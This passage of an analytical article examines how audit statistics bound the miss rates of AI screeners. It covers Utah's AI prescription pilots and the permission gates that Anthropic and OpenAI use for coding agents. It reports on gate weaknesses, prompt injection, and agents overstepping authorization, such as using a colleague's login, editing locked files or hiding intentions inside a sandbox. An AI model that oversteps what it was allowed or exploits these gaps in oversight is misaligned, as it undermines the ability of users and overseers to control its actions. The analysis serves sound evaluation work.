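Repeat patients make the cases less independent. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people return almost immediately for a second or third prescription. Suppose 1,000 clean renewals came from 250 patients with four each. If the AI overlooks a patient's kidney disease, it may do so every time, so checking all four renewals could add little to checking one. In the worst case the bound is 3 / 250, or 1.2%, rather than 0.3%. The same applies to an agent's commands within a single coding session. Operators can reduce the problem by sampling patients or sessions and checking one case from each.

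Changes to the screener can make earlier audits irrelevant. If the company updates the model after 700 of 1,000 clean checks, only the last 300 apply to the current version, and the bound rises from 0.3% to 1%. Doctronic's plan to tune its system to approve more medications would be such a change.

The operator can recover some of the lost evidence by running old cases through the new version. The most useful cases are deferrals that reviewers judged harmful, because if the new version passes one, that is a new miss. This won't work as well if the new version asks patients different questions, since the old files won't contain the answers.

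Reviewers also overlook harmful cases, so an audit sample may contain misses even when they find none. If they catch a share s of the misses in a sample of n passes, the upper bound on the miss rate becomes 3 / (n × s). For 1,000 audited passes, the bound rises from 0.3% to 0.43% if reviewers catch 70% of the misses. With the 13.6% detection rate of the testers in Anthropic's experiment, it would be 2.2%, or about 220 misses in 10,000 passes. Legal reviewers also overlook relevant documents, and in an earlier study by Grossman and Cormack they identified 59% of them on average.

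Mixing audited passes with deferrals, and hiding which is which, keeps reviewers from assuming that a case is safe because the screener passed it. It also makes harmful cases less rare in the queue, which should make them easier to notice. Adding seeded cases gives an estimate of s. Ahmadia and colleagues suggest that reviewers take a second look once they know how the software classified each document, and log every verdict they change. Reviewers can then correct mistakes while keeping a record of how often the software's answer changed their minds.

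For dangers that aren't in the file, s is close to zero, so some audited passes need to be checked against the patient's full medical record.

The bounds also don't account for severity. A clean audit of 1,000 renewals gives the same upper bound, 0.3% of passes, for missing routine tests and for potentially fatal drug interactions. That may be good enough for the tests, but if one such interaction is as bad as 10,000 physician reviews, a 0.3% risk is as bad as 30 reviews per renewal. The audit therefore can't rule out that a physician should review every renewal. Operators should set a separate limit for each level of severity. No practical audit will be large enough for the most serious and rarest harms, so for those, operators have to rely more on seeded cases and fixed rules.

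### Dividing a review budget

Every deferred case needs a decision, so an operator with a fixed number of reviews can audit passed cases only by deferring fewer cases. For example, the hypothetical screener described earlier receives 10,000 cases, 100 of them harmful, and passes 10 of the harmful ones at a deferral rate of 28%.

| Use of reviews | Reviews per harmful case found |
|---|---|
| Raising the deferral rate from 10% to 28% | 72 |
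| Raising the deferral rate from 28% to 50% | 367 |
| Random audit of passes at a deferral rate of 28% | 720 |

If the screener ranks cases reasonably well, extra deferrals will stop more harm than random audits. Audits are still useful because the operator doesn't know how well the screener ranks cases.

If the operator used all 3,000 reviews on deferred cases, the screener would pass about 9 or 10 harmful cases. Deferring 2,700 cases and auditing 300 passed ones would raise that to about 11, but the audit would probably reveal a serious problem. If the screener were passing 100 harmful cases, the audit would find about four of them, and it would find none less than 2% of the time. One audit of 300 can't show that misses are very rare, but results from repeated audits can be combined if the screener doesn't change. After ten rounds, reviewers would have checked 3,000 passed cases and found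 about five misses, enough for a rough estimate of the miss rate.

More of the budget should go to audits when the screener is new or has just changed, because the operator knows least about it then. Some should also go to rechecking reviewers' decisions on deferrals. For a final check of 2,400 documents, Grossman and Cormack propose reading 400 that the legal team selected, 400 that its reviewers rejected and 1,600 that the software discarded. If none of the 1,600 is relevant, they put the upper limit on the share of discarded documents that are relevant at 0.23%. This is slightly above the 0.19% that the rule of three gives, because they use a two-sided interval.

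An operator could estimate the combined miss rate of the screener and its reviewers by using the same proportions for deferrals that reviewers stopped, deferrals they let through and cases the screener passed. Checking mostly passes also makes statistical sense. In the example with 10,000 requests and a miss rate of 40%, reviewers who could check only a small sample of passes and deferrals would estimate the miss rate most precisely by making about 72% of their checks on passes.

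The misses that an audit finds can also help the operator decide how to spend the next budget. If the screener's risk estimates for them were just below the cut-off, deferring more cases should catch others like them. If it rated them as very safe, the money would probably be better spent on fuller records.

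## What do published error rates for coding-agent gates show?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tested how many dangerous actions their coding agents' gates catch, whereas Utah hasn't published a miss rate for its AI prescription renewals. Published miss rates for Anthropic's gate range from under 6% to over 80%, depending on the test cases.

### How the gates decide

Anthropic's gate, auto mode, lets the agent read and search files without review, and do anything the user's own narrow permission rules allow. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, because the user can review those changes in version control. A classifier checks everything else, including most shell commands (text instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes outside the project.

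The classifier starts with a quick yes-or-no filter instructed to block when in doubt. If the filter flags an action, a slower reasoning step makes the final decision. Both steps receive the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and the results because they may contain hostile instructions. As a result, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

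OpenAI's Codex agent works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands. OpenAI's gate, Auto-review, checks only requests to do something outside the sandbox, such as connecting to the internet. A separate AI agent approves or refuses each request. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation page, this reviewer usually receives the results of earlier actions as well as the user's messages, and it can look up missing information, though it rarely does. It therefore has context that Anthropic's classifier lacks, but it also reads material that could mislead it.

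### Refusals and interruptions

Like auto mode, Auto-review sends most refusals, with a reason, to the agent instead of to a person. It tells the agent to stop and ask the user if it can't find a safer route, and it interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use.

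| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Auto-review approved | 713 |
| Auto-review refused, and the agent found a safer route | 4 |
| Auto-review refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, the agent would have stopped for a person 720 times. Auto-review cut that to three, lowering the deferral rate from 7.2% to 0.03%, but the requests were just as doubtful. The three interruptions were the cases where the agent found no other route after a refusal. They don't include the four refusals it worked around or any dangerous request the reviewer approved.

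Claude Code originally ended a run after repeated blocks if there was no user to ask. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, such a run now continues without the blocked action. Its deferral rate is therefore zero, however many actions the classifier blocks.

Blocks can also be common in sessions with a user. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct.

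### Anthropic's March evaluation

Anthropic published error rates for auto mode on 25 March 2026. The real dangerous actions in the test were "overeager", meaning the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorized.

| Test cases | Measure | Quick filter alone | Filter and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | False alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
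| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step runs only on actions that the filter has flagged, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch anything the filter missed. It cleared about 95% of the false alarms, but also about 11% of the overeager actions that the filter had rightly flagged, which raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%.

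Whether this was a good trade depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous and resembles the 52 in the test. Over 10,000 actions, the reasoning step prevents about 810 needless blocks and lets through about one more dangerous action. The step is worthwhile if a miss is less than about 780 times as bad as a needless block. If only 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, that threshold rises to about 7,800 times.

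A needless block usually leads to one retry, but each block counts toward a limit of 20. An agent would reach that limit after about 235 harmless actions with the filter alone, or about 5,000 with the reasoning step. Many users turn on auto mode to avoid prompts, so a gate that kept returning to manual approval would be of little benefit to them.

The 17% is a rough estimate, since it corresponds to about 9 misses in 52, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The 5.7% is much more precise, with an interval of about 4% to 7%, but it covers only one kind of danger, and Anthropic generated the test cases.

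The way Anthropic collected the 52 actions could also make the miss rate too low. Either an employee had refused the action at the time or a later check had flagged it, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The classifier may be more likely to miss those too. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, people were less likely to reject commands that the classifier had allowed.

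The false alarm rate is also uncertain, because Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that the actions blocked in the sample of 10,000 were harmless. If a few of them were dangerous, the true false alarm rate is below 0.4%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorized by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent then overwrites the code's shared history. The classifier treats the request as permission to do this. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

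It also varied the information given to the classifier. Adding the agent's explanations and the results of its actions worsened performance on overeager actions. Removing the user's messages gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

### OpenAI's usability and safety figures

Trębacz and colleagues report approval rates under "usability" and detection rates under "safety".

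| Heading | What OpenAI measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Usability | Share of reviewed requests that Auto-review approved | 99.1% |
| Usability | Share of all actions that went ahead, including those inside the sandbox | 99.93% |
| Safety | Share of synthetic overeager actions refused | 90.3% |
| Safety | Share of synthetic prompt injection cases refused | 99.3% |
| Safety | Share of tasks in a hard monitoring test with at least one refusal | 96.1% |

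Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that the agent reads, to turn it away from the user's task.

Separating usability from safety makes sense because a reviewer that approved every request would score 100% on both usability measures and zero on all the safety measures. A high approval rate shows that the gate rarely blocks the agent, but not that the approved actions were safe.

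Suppose all seven refusals among the snapshot's 720 requests were correct. The 99% approval rate is then consistent with both a high and a low catch rate. If Auto-review catches 90% of dangerous requests, about eight of the 720 were dangerous and it approved one of them. If it catches only 20%, 35 were dangerous and it approved 28.

The 99.93% figure is even less informative about safety, because it counts every action inside the sandbox as approved. An operator could raise it by allowing more actions without review.

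The safety figures also have weaknesses. OpenAI used synthetic cases because its internal traffic contained too few dangerous actions. The 99.3% rate covers three categories of prompt injection, and it falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it didn't consider them serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. They may be right, but reconsidering only the misses can only improve the result, as with the second reviews in Utah. OpenAI would also need to recheck some of the refusals it counted as correct by the same standard.

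In the 96.1% figure, a task counts as caught if the reviewer refuses any action in it, even a harmless one. At a false alarm rate of 0.9%, a task with 50 reviewed actions has about a 36% chance of at least one needless refusal, so some of the long tasks counted as caught could have been caught by accident.

### Ambiguous permission

An independent test in April 2026 produced a much less favourable result for auto mode. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the limits of the task were not. For example, a user might want old branches removed without specifying which ones. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of the dangerous ones (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

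*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, BestHub's summary of the study, gives the total counts. The first two columns below follow from those totals and the published rates.

| | Classifier checked | Outside the classifier's view | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, blocked | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Dangerous, allowed | 64 | 51 | 115 |
| Harmless, blocked | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Harmless, allowed | 47 | 42 | 89 |
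| Total | 160 | 93 | 253 |

The classifier never checked 93 of the actions, because they were edits to files inside the project. Among the 160 it did check, the miss rate was 64 out of 91, or 70.3%. The unchecked edits therefore explain only a small part of the difference from Anthropic's 17%, and the choice of cases explains most of it.

Both figures can be right, because a miss rate is an average over a particular set of dangerous actions. Ji and colleagues chose situations in which permission was unclear, where Anthropic had found its classifier made most of its mistakes. If a tenth of the dangerous actions in real use were like theirs and the rest were like Anthropic's 52, the overall miss rate would be about 23%. If half were like theirs, it would be 49%. An operator needs to know its own mix of cases before it can use either figure.

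BestHub reports that the miss rate fell from 94.4% for actions on a single item to 77.6% for actions on broader groups. The false alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8% when the stakes were higher. An AI model labelled the actions as dangerous or harmless and people checked the labels, so some labels in borderline cases could be disputed.

#### Actions the classifier never checks

The miss rate for auto mode as a whole should include the 51 dangerous edits that the classifier never checked, because the gate let them go ahead without a person deciding on them. Excluding them would also let an operator lower the miss rate by checking fewer actions. If auto mode had also skipped checks on the 64 dangerous actions that its classifier wrongly allowed, the miss rate among checked actions would have been zero, but the same 115 dangerous actions would have gone ahead.

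The 70.3% is still useful to developers because it measures how well the classifier performs on the actions it receives. They need a better classifier to reduce the 64 misses, and they need to send it more actions to reduce the 51.

Anthropic exempts project edits from the classifier because users can review them later. That is reasonable for ordinary code, but some files control other things. In the clean-up tasks, the usual command was sometimes unavailable, so the agent changed the records that tracked the items instead. The overall miss rate for these tasks was 92.9%. Such edits could be less common in real projects, where the usual command may be available more often. Auto mode's classifier now checks edits to certain protected files, but most edits inside the project still skip it.

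OpenAI's figures need the same caution because the 90.3% covers only requests that reach the reviewer, and 9,280 of the 10,000 actions in the snapshot did not. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could act inside the sandbox without Auto-review checking its actions. The sandbox limits the harm, but an agent can still delete or damage files it has permission to edit.

### Rare dangers and needless blocks

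Even a false alarm rate of 0.4% can mean that most blocks are mistakes. The table applies Anthropic's March rates to 100,000 actions.

| Dangerous actions | Correct blocks | Needless blocks | Share of blocks that are needless | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 396 | 32% | 170 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 400 | 83% | 17 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 400 | 98% | 2 |

If 100 out of 100,000 actions are dangerous, the classifier blocks 83 of those 100. It also blocks 0.4% of the 99,900 harmless actions, or about 400. So about 83% of its blocks are needless, even though it allows 99.6% of harmless actions.

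The uncertainty about the miss rate hardly affects this result. The share of blocks that are needless is 81% with a miss rate of 9% and 85% with a miss rate of 30%. A user who judges auto mode by its blocks will mostly learn how rare dangerous actions are in their work.

They can be rare in one kind of work and common in another. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway and had an AI model play the user from there. They tested three agents in three situations:

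- The user only asked questions, so the agent had no reason to change anything.
- The agent's own login failed, and a colleague's login details were in a nearby file.
- The agent needed to edit a file that was locked.

The agents overstepped in between 1% and 94% of sessions, depending on the agent and the situation, and the situation mattered more than the agent. All three agents used the colleague's login in only 1–6% of sessions. Most of the overreach was mild, and the agents' average scores were between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10. These rates are for agents rather than gates, but they show why an operator can't use another company's estimate of how common dangerous actions are.

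### Later tests

The March and April figures describe a version of auto mode that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default classifier now uses Claude Sonnet 5, and Anthropic has changed the classifier's rules and inputs, so the current gate could have quite different error rates. Testers who deliberately looked for weaknesses (red-teaming) found some in both companies' gates, and Anthropic reports that changes to its classifier cut the miss rate on red-teaming tests from 12% to 7%.

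Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, measured how often tasks ended in harm. On 682 tasks where a normal request could lead to damage, harm occurred in 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval step. On 102 tasks where the damage came from a tool that the command ran, the rates were 62.7% and 71.6%. The agent sometimes avoided the harm by itself, so these are not miss rates. The researchers used a non-Anthropic model as the classifier and ran the no-approval condition in a different agent program, so the results are only a rough guide to what auto mode achieves with Anthropic's models.

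They attribute the remaining harm to commands whose text doesn't reveal what they will do. A standard clean-up command might remove temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on how each project defines "clean". A classifier that reads only the command can't tell which it will remove.

Wu and colleagues therefore ran each command in an isolated environment that they could restore, then gave the approver a report of what the command had changed. They replaced auto mode's classifier with this system and kept the agent and the approving model the same.

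| | Auto mode's classifier | Approver with a report of effects |
|---|---|---|
| Harm on the 682 tasks | 14.8% | 10.0% |
| Harm on the 102 tasks with a damaging tool | 62.7% | 6.9% |
| Matching harmless tasks wrongly blocked | 3.9% | 2.0% |

Both kinds of error fell. Without the report, the researchers' own approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks, so being stricter was a poor substitute for better information. Restoring the environment can't undo a message that has already left it, so the researchers switched off network access.

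Clearer rules can also reduce both kinds of error. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested models on synthetic actions labelled against 28 rules. Adding examples and counterexamples to the rules raised one model's detection rate from 89.3% to 98.2% and cut its needless interruptions from 30.6% to 4.8% of 252 harmless actions. Beno works for Agent Approve, which sells tools for approving agents' actions. The examples may also have taught the models how the labellers interpreted the rules, which would help less where users disagree about what is allowed. But detection also improved for 22 of 23 models on 16 scenarios he wrote after the initial studies.

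A gate that isn't working can also have a low miss rate. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave AI reviewers the same operation with valid permission in some cases and invalid permission in others. One small model allowed none of the 80 forbidden requests, but 58 of those blocks happened because its answer was in an unusable format. It also allowed only 10 of the 80 permitted requests. When the researchers forced it to use a valid format, it allowed 71 of the permitted requests and still none of the forbidden ones. In repeat runs with the valid format, it allowed up to six forbidden requests.

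Claude Code likewise denies an action if Anthropic's server fails to return a verdict. That is a safe default, but an operator should count these denials separately. Otherwise, a technical fault would make the classifier appear better at catching dangerous actions.

The same study gives another example of how much results depend on the test cases. A reviewer called Safeguard made no mistakes on 160 cases the researchers wrote. But on 1,215 requests from public examples of access rules, it wrongly refused 174 of the 767 permitted requests. Using it as a second check after a stronger model prevented one wrong approval but blocked 171 permitted requests.

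### The flagged sessions

Anthropic's August comparison used real work instead of test cases, drawn from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. Anthropic found severe, unrequested harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

The grading model scored sessions from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severe harm meant a severity score of at least 7, the level of deleting rows from a live database. The gap between the modes remained at every level of severity Anthropic tested, so it doesn't depend on the cut-off of 7.

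The main problem is that both percentages are shares of flagged sessions. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions. Severe harm in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions would then amount to 63 sessions in each mode, so the two modes would have produced the same number of severely harmful sessions, at least among those flagged.

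The safety systems could flag auto mode sessions more often if those sessions run longer, or if the systems react to commands that the classifier then blocks. They could also flag auto mode sessions less often, in which case the comparison understates auto mode's advantage. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged sessions in each mode, or how many it graded.

Under "manual approval", some actions also run without a person approving them, because many users have rules that allow whole types of command without a prompt. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, which could explain some of the gap. That would be a real benefit of auto mode, but it wouldn't show that its classifier has better judgement than an attentive person.

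Anthropic could run a fairer comparison by randomly assigning new users a default mode and grading a random sample of all their sessions. If severe harm occurred in 63 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 24 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, Anthropic would have to grade about 45,000 sessions in each mode to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

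## What happens when these rates decide how much human review remains?

Anthropic decided for itself when its classifier was good enough to replace most permission prompts. In Utah, the state decides when companies can reduce human review. Its newest prescription pilot requires a company to reach a set agreement rate before physicians review less of its AI's work.

The company, Nolla Health, began offering Utah adults first prescriptions for acne on 5 October 2026. Patients enter their medical history and scan their face, and the software scores the acne and picks from eight medicines applied to the skin (HealthDay, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State*, 2026). The pilot excludes pregnant patients and people with severe acne or weakened immune systems (Cybernews, *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*). If the AI's confidence is too low to recommend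 a treatment, it refers the patient to a physician (KDXU, *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*).

### Conditions for Nolla and August AI

ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes Nolla's description of three stages. The first lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

| Stage | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians must approve every prescription before it goes out |
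| 2 | Next 400 | A physician reviews every prescription afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect |

Accounts differ on the details. ABC News gives "up to 500" patients for stage two and HealthDay gives 400, but the two figures are consistent if 500 is the running total. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in stage two and weekly samples in stage three, while Nolla promises reviews at least weekly and then monthly.

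Nolla says that to advance, it must reach 95% agreement with physicians, have no serious adverse events and get the state's written approval. *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a summary of the agreements by the law firm Holland & Knight, also gives the 95% figure, but its second condition is that the AI must miss no "hard stops", patients who don't qualify for the drug and whom the AI should send straight to a physician.

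The two versions of the second condition measure different things, because a patient can have a serious reaction to a drug the AI was right to prescribe and may come to no harm when the AI misses a hard stop. The hard-stop version is more useful for judging the screener because it counts misses. Doctronic's agreement doesn't require that count.

The main text of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets a twelve-month term and leaves the safety protocol to Nolla's proposal, an attached schedule. All parties must sign any change to the proposal. Doctronic's terms of service once disclaimed liability for physical harm. The agreement forbids Nolla from doing the same, which gives the company a financial reason to avoid misses that don't show up in its agreement rate.

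August AI also has a new agreement with Utah and, much like Doctronic, would renew existing prescriptions for adults in stable health. Holland & Knight report that its system compares each request with the Surescripts database and screens for drug interactions and suicidal thoughts. At first, prescribers would review renewals before they reach patients. Later, they would review them only afterwards. August AI has to meet performance benchmarks and, according to HealthDay, get written approval before it reduces review. The pilot hadn't begun by 8 October.

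An agreement rate of 95% would be weaker evidence of safety for August AI than for Nolla. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, told the Los Angeles Times that the most likely side effects of its acne drugs are redness, dryness and peeling. Drugs for chronic conditions can cause far more harm, so the 5% of cases with disagreement could include much more dangerous mistakes.

### Reaching 95% by chance

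With a sample of only 100 patients, luck can decide whether a company advances. Suppose each patient gets one prescription and the cases are independent. Nolla reaches 95% agreement if physicians disagree with five prescriptions or fewer.

| True agreement rate | Chance of reaching 95% on 100 patients | Chance of reaching 95% on 400 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | Less than 0.1% |
| 93% | 29% | 7% |
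| 95% | 62% | 56% |
| 96% | 79% | 87% |
| 97% | 92% | 99% |

The first stage would usually stop an AI with a true agreement rate of 90%, but one with a rate of 93% would pass more than a quarter of the time. The second stage is much stricter, but prescriptions in that stage go out before anyone reviews them.

The rule can also hold back an AI that meets the standard. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases. If the true rate in the pilot were exactly 96%, the AI would still fail the first stage about one time in five.

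A company that falls short could try again. The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already* reports that the agreement sets 100 patients as only a minimum for stage one. If Nolla could be judged on a fresh group of 100 each time, an AI with a true rate of 93% would have a 64% chance of passing within three attempts. Trying again would help much less if each attempt counted all patients so far.

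Physicians would have to agree with at least 99 of the first 100 prescriptions to show with 95% confidence that the true agreement rate is above 95%. An AI with a true rate of 97% would usually fail that test, so a state that wanted strong evidence and a fair chance for good systems to pass would need a larger sample.

The result also depends on how the state combines the two physicians' verdicts. If each physician questions 5% of prescriptions and their doubts are unrelated, both approve about 90% of prescriptions, and at least one approves nearly 100%. The same AI would therefore fail if the state counts only prescriptions that both physicians approve, but pass easily if one approval is enough.

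### Rare harm

An AI can agree with physicians 95% of the time and still miss every dangerous case, if dangerous cases are rare. Suppose one patient in 100 has a hard stop, and the AI misses every one. If physicians also question 3% of the other prescriptions, the agreement rate is still about 96%.

The hard-stop condition should catch such an AI, but only if some patients have hard stops. If one patient in 100 has one on average, there is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 does. Even if five do, an AI that misses a fifth of hard stops has a 33% chance of catching all five. Physicians also can't count misses they don't recognize.

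A condition of no serious adverse events is weaker still. If one prescription in 1,000 caused a serious event, there would be a 90% chance of seeing none among 100 patients and a 61% chance among 500. In stage one, physicians also stop the prescriptions they consider unsafe, so an absence of injuries is little evidence of what would have happened without their review.

### Raising the rates without making the screener safer

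Nolla's AI refers patients when it lacks confidence, and the agreement rate covers the prescriptions it generates, so the company could raise the rate by referring more patients. Suppose physicians would agree with 93 of 100 prescriptions, and four of the seven disagreements are among ten patients with unusual skin. If the AI refers those ten, physicians agree with 87 of the remaining 90, or 97%.

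This is safe as long as the AI keeps referring such patients. But if the company relaxes the cut-off once it reaches stage three, the AI will start prescribing for a kind of patient that physicians hardly saw in the first two stages. The state could prevent this by requiring the company to fix the cut-off before stage one and to restart the stage if the cut-off changes.

A company can lower its system's over-caution rate by having it defer fewer cases. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz has said that the company can tune its system to approve more medications. A company that tunes its system to reviewers' verdicts can improve both its agreement and over-caution rates while misses rise.

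The table shows 1,000 invented renewal requests. Reviewers judge each one from the file alone. A request is harmful if the patient's full record would show that the drug is unsafe. A deferred patient has a video visit, where the physician would discover any danger.

| Type of request | Number | Reviewers would stop | Harmful | Old setting | New setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 700 | 14 | 4 | Pass | Pass |
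| No recent blood test | 60 | 40 | 2 | Pass | Defer |
| Vague new symptom | 160 | 0 | 12 | Defer | Pass |
| Clear warning sign | 80 | 80 | 14 | Defer | Defer |

The company has changed the AI to follow its reviewers' advice. The AI now defers requests without a blood test, because reviewers often wanted one. It also passes patients with vague symptoms, since the reviewers saw no reason to defer them.

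| | Old setting | New setting |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on passes | 93% | 98% |
| Over-caution rate | 67% | 14% |
| Deferral rate | 24% | 14% |
| Misses | 6 | 16 |
| Miss rate | 19% | 50% |

If 95% agreement were the condition for reducing review, the old setting would fail and the new one would qualify, even though the new one misses more than twice as many harmful cases. This can happen without anyone cheating. Auditing the cases the screener passed against full medical records could reveal the increase in misses.

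### California's disengagement reports

People have also treated a handover rate as a safety score for self-driving cars. Under rules adopted in 2014, California required companies testing these cars with a driver on board to report their disengagements each year. These were returns to manual control because the system had detected a failure or because the driver had to take over immediately for safety. The count therefore combined events resembling a screener's deferrals with events resembling a reviewer overruling the screener.

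Companies had a lot of discretion over the second kind. In its first report, Google listed 341 disengagements over about 424,000 miles, but it explained that its cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons. It replayed drivers' takeovers in simulation to help decide which had been necessary for safety. A company that counted more takeovers as necessary would report more disengagements for the same driving.

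News outlets nevertheless ranked companies by miles per disengagement. For 2019, the Chinese company Baidu ranked above Waymo, the successor to Google's project, with about 18,000 miles per disengagement against 13,000. Baidu had driven about 108,000 miles with six disengagements, while Waymo had driven 1.45 million with 110. With only six events, Baidu's true figure could plausibly have been between 8,000 and 49,000 miles, so chance alone could explain its lead.

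A company could also improve its score by repeating easy routes, although it would learn more from difficult ones. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the self-driving company Cruise, argued in 2020 that miles on quiet suburban roads were not comparable with miles in central San Francisco. Waymo said the figures gave no useful insight into its system's abilities and that most of its driving took place outside California.

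The safety researcher Philip Koopman warned that if a company testing self-driving cars wants fewer disengagements, its test drivers may wait longer before taking over, which puts other people on the road at risk. A prescription company could create similar pressure by asking its physicians to question fewer of the AI's recommendations.

In 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing the disengagement count with reports of specific events, including system failures, hard braking and stuck vehicles. These events indicate danger more directly than a disengagement does, but their number would still depend partly on which roads a company chose.

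### A miss test and independent reviewers

Before reducing review, a state could require a test of the miss rate on a fixed number of harmful cases. If Nolla's AI caught all of 59 seeded patients with hard stops, that would show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of such patients. However, an AI that misses 1% would pass only 55% of the time. A test that uses 93 patients and allows one miss gives the same 95% confidence, and the AI that misses 1% would pass it 76% of the time.

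The state or an independent evaluator should write the test cases and keep them secret, because a company that knows them can tune its system to catch them. Nolla says it has tested its AI on more than 10,000 cases, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. That total is little evidence of how often the AI misses hard stops unless Nolla also reports how many of the patients had them and how many of those the AI caught.

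Independent reviewers matter because someone who works for the company may be reluctant to disagree with its product. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical advisor, is also one of the physicians overseeing the pilot. HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the state's medical licensing board will oversee the prescription reviews, which should partly offset any such reluctance. Nolla was the first company to meet the board before the state approved its pilot.

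The agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also allows outside auditors vetted by the office to receive Nolla's data for "statistical validation". The company must first remove patients' identities from individual records. Auditors could still recalculate the agreement rate and look for missed hard stops in the files. But they could not check a patient's hospital record for a danger missing from the file, unless someone linked the two before removing the patient's identity.

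### Changes to the model

Evidence from stage one applies to the version of the AI that physicians reviewed. The agreement requires signatures for changes to the proposal, so treating patients from the age of 13, as Fadul hopes to do, would presumably need them. It is less clear whether a model update would, because it could change the AI's decisions without changing the proposal's text.

A workable rule would require the company to report every update and repeat the seeded test before release. The company could also run the new version on old cases and have physicians check those where the decision changed. If the update changes 30 decisions in 1,000, reading those 30 takes much less work than repeating the first stage. A larger change, such as a new model or a new kind of patient, would justify requiring advance approval again.

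### When to restore review

The reported conditions for Nolla determine when human review can be reduced. The state also needs to decide in advance when to increase it again, because a company that has already cut its physician staff will have a reason to argue that each bad month was a fluke.

Coding agents already have an automatic rule of this kind. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, goes back to asking the user after repeated blocks. This rule responds to a gate that blocks too much, but a gate that wrongly passed every command would never trigger it, so a safety rule must also respond to misses.

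For Nolla, one missed hard stop could be enough to restore full review. A threshold for disagreements is harder to set because some will occur by chance. For example, if the AI issues 200 prescriptions a month in stage three and a physician checks 20 of them, the state could restore full review when the physician disagrees with three or more.

| True agreement rate | Chance of restoring review in a given month | Average wait |
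|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2% | About 4 years |
| 93% | 16% | About 6 months |
| 80% | 79% | Just over a month |

A severe failure would show up quickly, but a fall from 97% to 93% would take about six months to trigger the rule. The AI would issue about 1,200 prescriptions in that time. Checking more cases for the first few months after each update, when a fall is most likely, would shorten the delay.

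Adverse events can also be a trigger. Nolla must report them to the state within 24 hours, and its patients complete weekly check-ins, so the company should learn of skin reactions fairly soon. August AI's renewals would need other signals, because a drug for a chronic condition can harm a patient for months before they notice.

### The case against permanent full review

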